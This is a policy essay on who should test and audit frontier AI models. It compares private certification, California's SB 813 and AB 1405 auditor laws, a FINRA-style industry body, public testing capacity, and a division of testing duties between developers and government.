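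Whether that is enough depends on how much money is at stake. If a lenient certifier would save a developer $40 million a year and the protection is worth $500 million a year, the developer does better with a strict certifier only if the lenient one is at least 8 percentage points more likely to lose its authorisation. A certifier with several large members might be fairly safe from losing its authorisation, because a government may hesitate to expose much of the industry to lawsuits. Thomas sees the opposite problem in small certifiers, where a company has few fellow members to pressure it.

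Protection from lawsuits is also a weak reward where the possible harm is greatest, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. If the developer is certified, victims of misuse lose their claim against the only party that might have been able to pay.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as a similar bargain. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. (Ball's paper says that the views in it are his own.) The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), read with the amendment dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), show how the reward for developers shrank:

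- In March 2025, certification was a defence to a lawsuit over injury or property damage.
- From May 2025, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise.
- In January 2026, the legislature's new draft dropped the presumption.

The legislature later also removed a planned state commission. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the commission would have written minimum standards and stricter ones for companies that wanted to go beyond the law.

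Under the version that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". Applicants must describe their methods and show that they are competent and independent. They may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending auditors, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

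Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Such an audit therefore gives the developer some evidence of care but no immunity. It could also hurt the developer in court if the auditors reported a fault and the developer did nothing about it.

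The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency and paying a yearly fee. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can break into a network probably isn't covered unless it is part of a compliance audit.

Registered auditors may not assess their own work or have a financial interest that could impair their judgement. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in the audited work at the developer during the previous 12 months. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so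 an auditor could apply the day after finishing. This is a weakness because developers are among the most attractive employers in the field.

Under AB 1405, the auditor must give its report to the developer and keep the supporting documents for ten years, but it doesn't have to send the report to the state. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration if it has had a chance to fix the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. The public can report misconduct, but outsiders will rarely see enough of an audit to recognise it.

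Together the two laws build part of the public side of a regulatory market. The state vets private auditors, but the laws don't require developers to use them. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. The laws could still matter if California later makes audits compulsory, because the state would already have a list of approved auditors. Supervising those auditors will cost the state money. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate for a July 2025 draft of the bill as $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the US testing centre's regular budget, but it would pay for supervising auditors rather than testing models.

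### An industry body under a federal agency

Thomas, a law student at Harvard, would make membership compulsory and let the industry write the first draft of the rules. He bases this on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that every American brokerage firm has to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 member firms and can ban them from the business. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

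For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join a self-regulatory organisation. Thomas suggests the Frontier Model Forum for this role, the same industry body that might host a pooled fund for evaluators. In April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI was a member. The self-regulatory organisation would charge its members fees, so it could offer market salaries without waiting for Congress to approve a budget.

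Suppose a model scored above a danger threshold on a biology test. Under the body's rules, the developer would have to run more tests and submit the results before releasing the model. If the developer released it anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. If the body did nothing, the federal agency could go to court itself.

One advantage is that small changes, such as replacing an outdated test, could take effect at once. The agency would then have a period in which to reverse them. Because membership is compulsory, a developer that spends a month on testing needn't lose customers to a domestic rival that skips it. The law could also let developers agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law, which normally restricts agreements between competitors.

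The main objection is that the industry would capture the body and run it for its own benefit. Thomas accepts that the risk is real and that a membership of perhaps a dozen companies, each with great political influence, concentrates power. He replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a public process with independent directors would at least be visible. A dozen companies are also easier to watch than 3,000 brokers.

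Evidence from finance gives some support to both sides. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The industry's self-regulatory body had not stopped the practice. The SEC then required that body to have more outside directors on its board, so government supervision led to a correction, but only after the damage had become public.

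The board would need similar protection from the start. Thomas would give each member company a seat, so with 12 members the board would need at least 13 independent directors to outvote them. Those directors would need their own technical staff, or they would depend on the companies to explain the tests they were voting on. Thomas thinks established companies would gain little from burdensome rules because building a frontier model already costs billions. But DeepSeek reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind DeepSeek-R1. Although that figure excludes the company's other costs, it suggests leading models won't always be so expensive.

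| Design | Who is answerable? | Who tests or audits? | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | What follows failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Every covered developer | A licensed private regulator | The developer | The developer, perhaps with a public payment | Fines or loss of a licence |
| Ball's certification | Developers that opt in | An authorised private body | The developer | Probably the developer | Loss of protection from misuse lawsuits |
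| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to arrange an audit | A designated or registered auditor | The developer | The developer | The auditor can lose its status |
| Industry body | Every developer above a set size | The body, or auditors under its rules | The body | Developers, through fees | Fines, suspension of a model or a ban |

In three of the four designs, the developer still picks the firm that checks it. In the fourth, the industry body, developers would no longer choose individually, but they would share control of the checker.

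### Building capacity before imposing duties

All these designs need public officials who can tell good safety work from bad. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should build that expertise first and hold off on heavy regulation. They think there is a real chance that AI will transform society within ten years, and that nobody knows which rules this will require. They add that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will be too late to respond well.

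They argue against early rules because they think legislators predict technology badly. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek released R1, a leading model that apparently would have fallen well below that threshold. But they think money spent on preparation is almost always worthwhile, even with a 95 percent chance of wasting it, because so much depends on getting the response right. They want governments to spend heavily on hiring, testing and secure information sharing, and suggest a reserve of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency.

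Without a duty on developers, public testers such as AISI and the US centre need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and they can't delay its release if they find a serious danger. A company is most likely to refuse access when it expects bad results.

The US government's short-lived export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 illustrate both the argument for preparing and its limits. Winter and Bullock had warned in April that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily. But the US testing centre had no legal role in the decision, so more staff alone might not have changed it.

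Winter and Bullock propose public capacity alongside some duties on developers. They support compulsory reporting and whistleblower protection now, followed by audits once reporting works. They estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also accept that an industry group can't force a company that leaves it to follow its standards. They therefore disagree with supporters of developer obligations mostly about how soon companies should face costly duties.

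Putting off federal duties on developers is risky because Congress passes laws slowly. It passed only 27 in 2023, a figure Winter and Bullock use to argue against abolishing state AI laws before a federal one exists. If a public test found a serious danger in May, Congress would be unlikely to pass a suitable law by the summer.

Legislators could reduce the problem with a conditional rule, one of the flexible methods Winter and Bullock recommend. Congress could pass a duty now that would take effect only when a public test showed that a model had crossed a stated threshold. Companies would have no extra work until then, and regulators would not have to wait for a new law. Somebody would still have to run the test, so the law would need to include a right of access from the first day.

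### Dividing the work by type

A government could also assign each kind of work to whoever is best placed to do it. Developers would have a duty to build and maintain the safeguards on their own models. The government would test for threats that can't be assessed without classified knowledge, and would pay for test methods and facilities that many companies can use.

The reasons for this division are fairly strong. Only the developer can retrain its model, watch for suspicious customers or secure its weights, and Ball lists several such tasks for which nobody else could take primary responsibility. Public testers may know how a foreign intelligence service attacks a power grid, which a developer's staff normally don't. A shared cyber range saves each developer from spending months building its own.

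The difficulty is that one release involves all three kinds of work. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, gives the government access the same day and hopes to start selling it on 1 April. The law gives the government 30 days to test it. On 20 March, government biologists find that users can bypass the model's safeguards and get help with one step in making a pathogen.

Because the test is classified, the biologists can't tell the developer which questions they asked, only that its biological safeguards are too weak. If the developer fixes the wrong thing, it can blame the vagueness of the warning, while the government can answer that it gave one. The government would largely solve this problem if it gave a few employees at each developer security clearances before they were needed.

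The developer takes two weeks to strengthen the safeguards and finishes on 3 April, three days after the 30-day period ended on 31 March. If the law then lets the developer release the model, customers will get strengthened safeguards that no outsider has checked. An extension like the one in the American AI Security Act would leave time for a second test. The law should also specify who has to request the extension, or each side may expect the other to do it.

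Suppose a developer runs a hacking test on a cyber range that a contractor built for the government, and its model passes. A criminal then uses the model to attack a hospital through a weakness that the range didn't include. The developer says it used the official test, the contractor says it built what the government ordered, and the government says the test was never meant to cover everything. To prevent this, a law could borrow SB 813's rule on audits and treat a passed government test as evidence that the developer took care, but not as conclusive proof. The developer would still have a reason to look for dangers that the official test omits.

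Shared methods also make it more likely that everyone will miss the same thing. If the developer's own tests miss 20 percent of dangers and the government's miss 30 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 6 percent of dangers get past both:

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

If both rely on the same publicly funded method, they may overlook the same dangers, and the figure could rise to as much as 20 percent. The developer's duty should therefore include running some tests of its own design, even though this gives up part of the saving from sharing a method.

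By the time of the hospital attack, the model on sale may no longer be a version that anyone tested. A developer that updates its model every week will have changed it several times since early April. The American AI Security Act would require new tests for a substantially modified version, but small changes can add up to a substantial one even if none looks substantial by itself. The developer could record which version each tester examined and use the shared tests to compare it with the current version at fixed intervals. The shared tests are easy to repeat, but the classified tests need scarce staff, so the government would have to decide which updates justify them.

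After release, too, the developer and the government may each see only some of the warning signs. The developer might notice a group of accounts asking odd questions about hospital software, while an intelligence agency knows that a criminal gang is planning an attack on hospitals. Each might miss the danger on its own. The state laws require developers to report certain incidents to state offices but don't require any federal agency to warn a developer about a threat to its customers or the public. A government that takes on classified testing would need a matching duty to share what it learns, at least with the developer's cleared staff.
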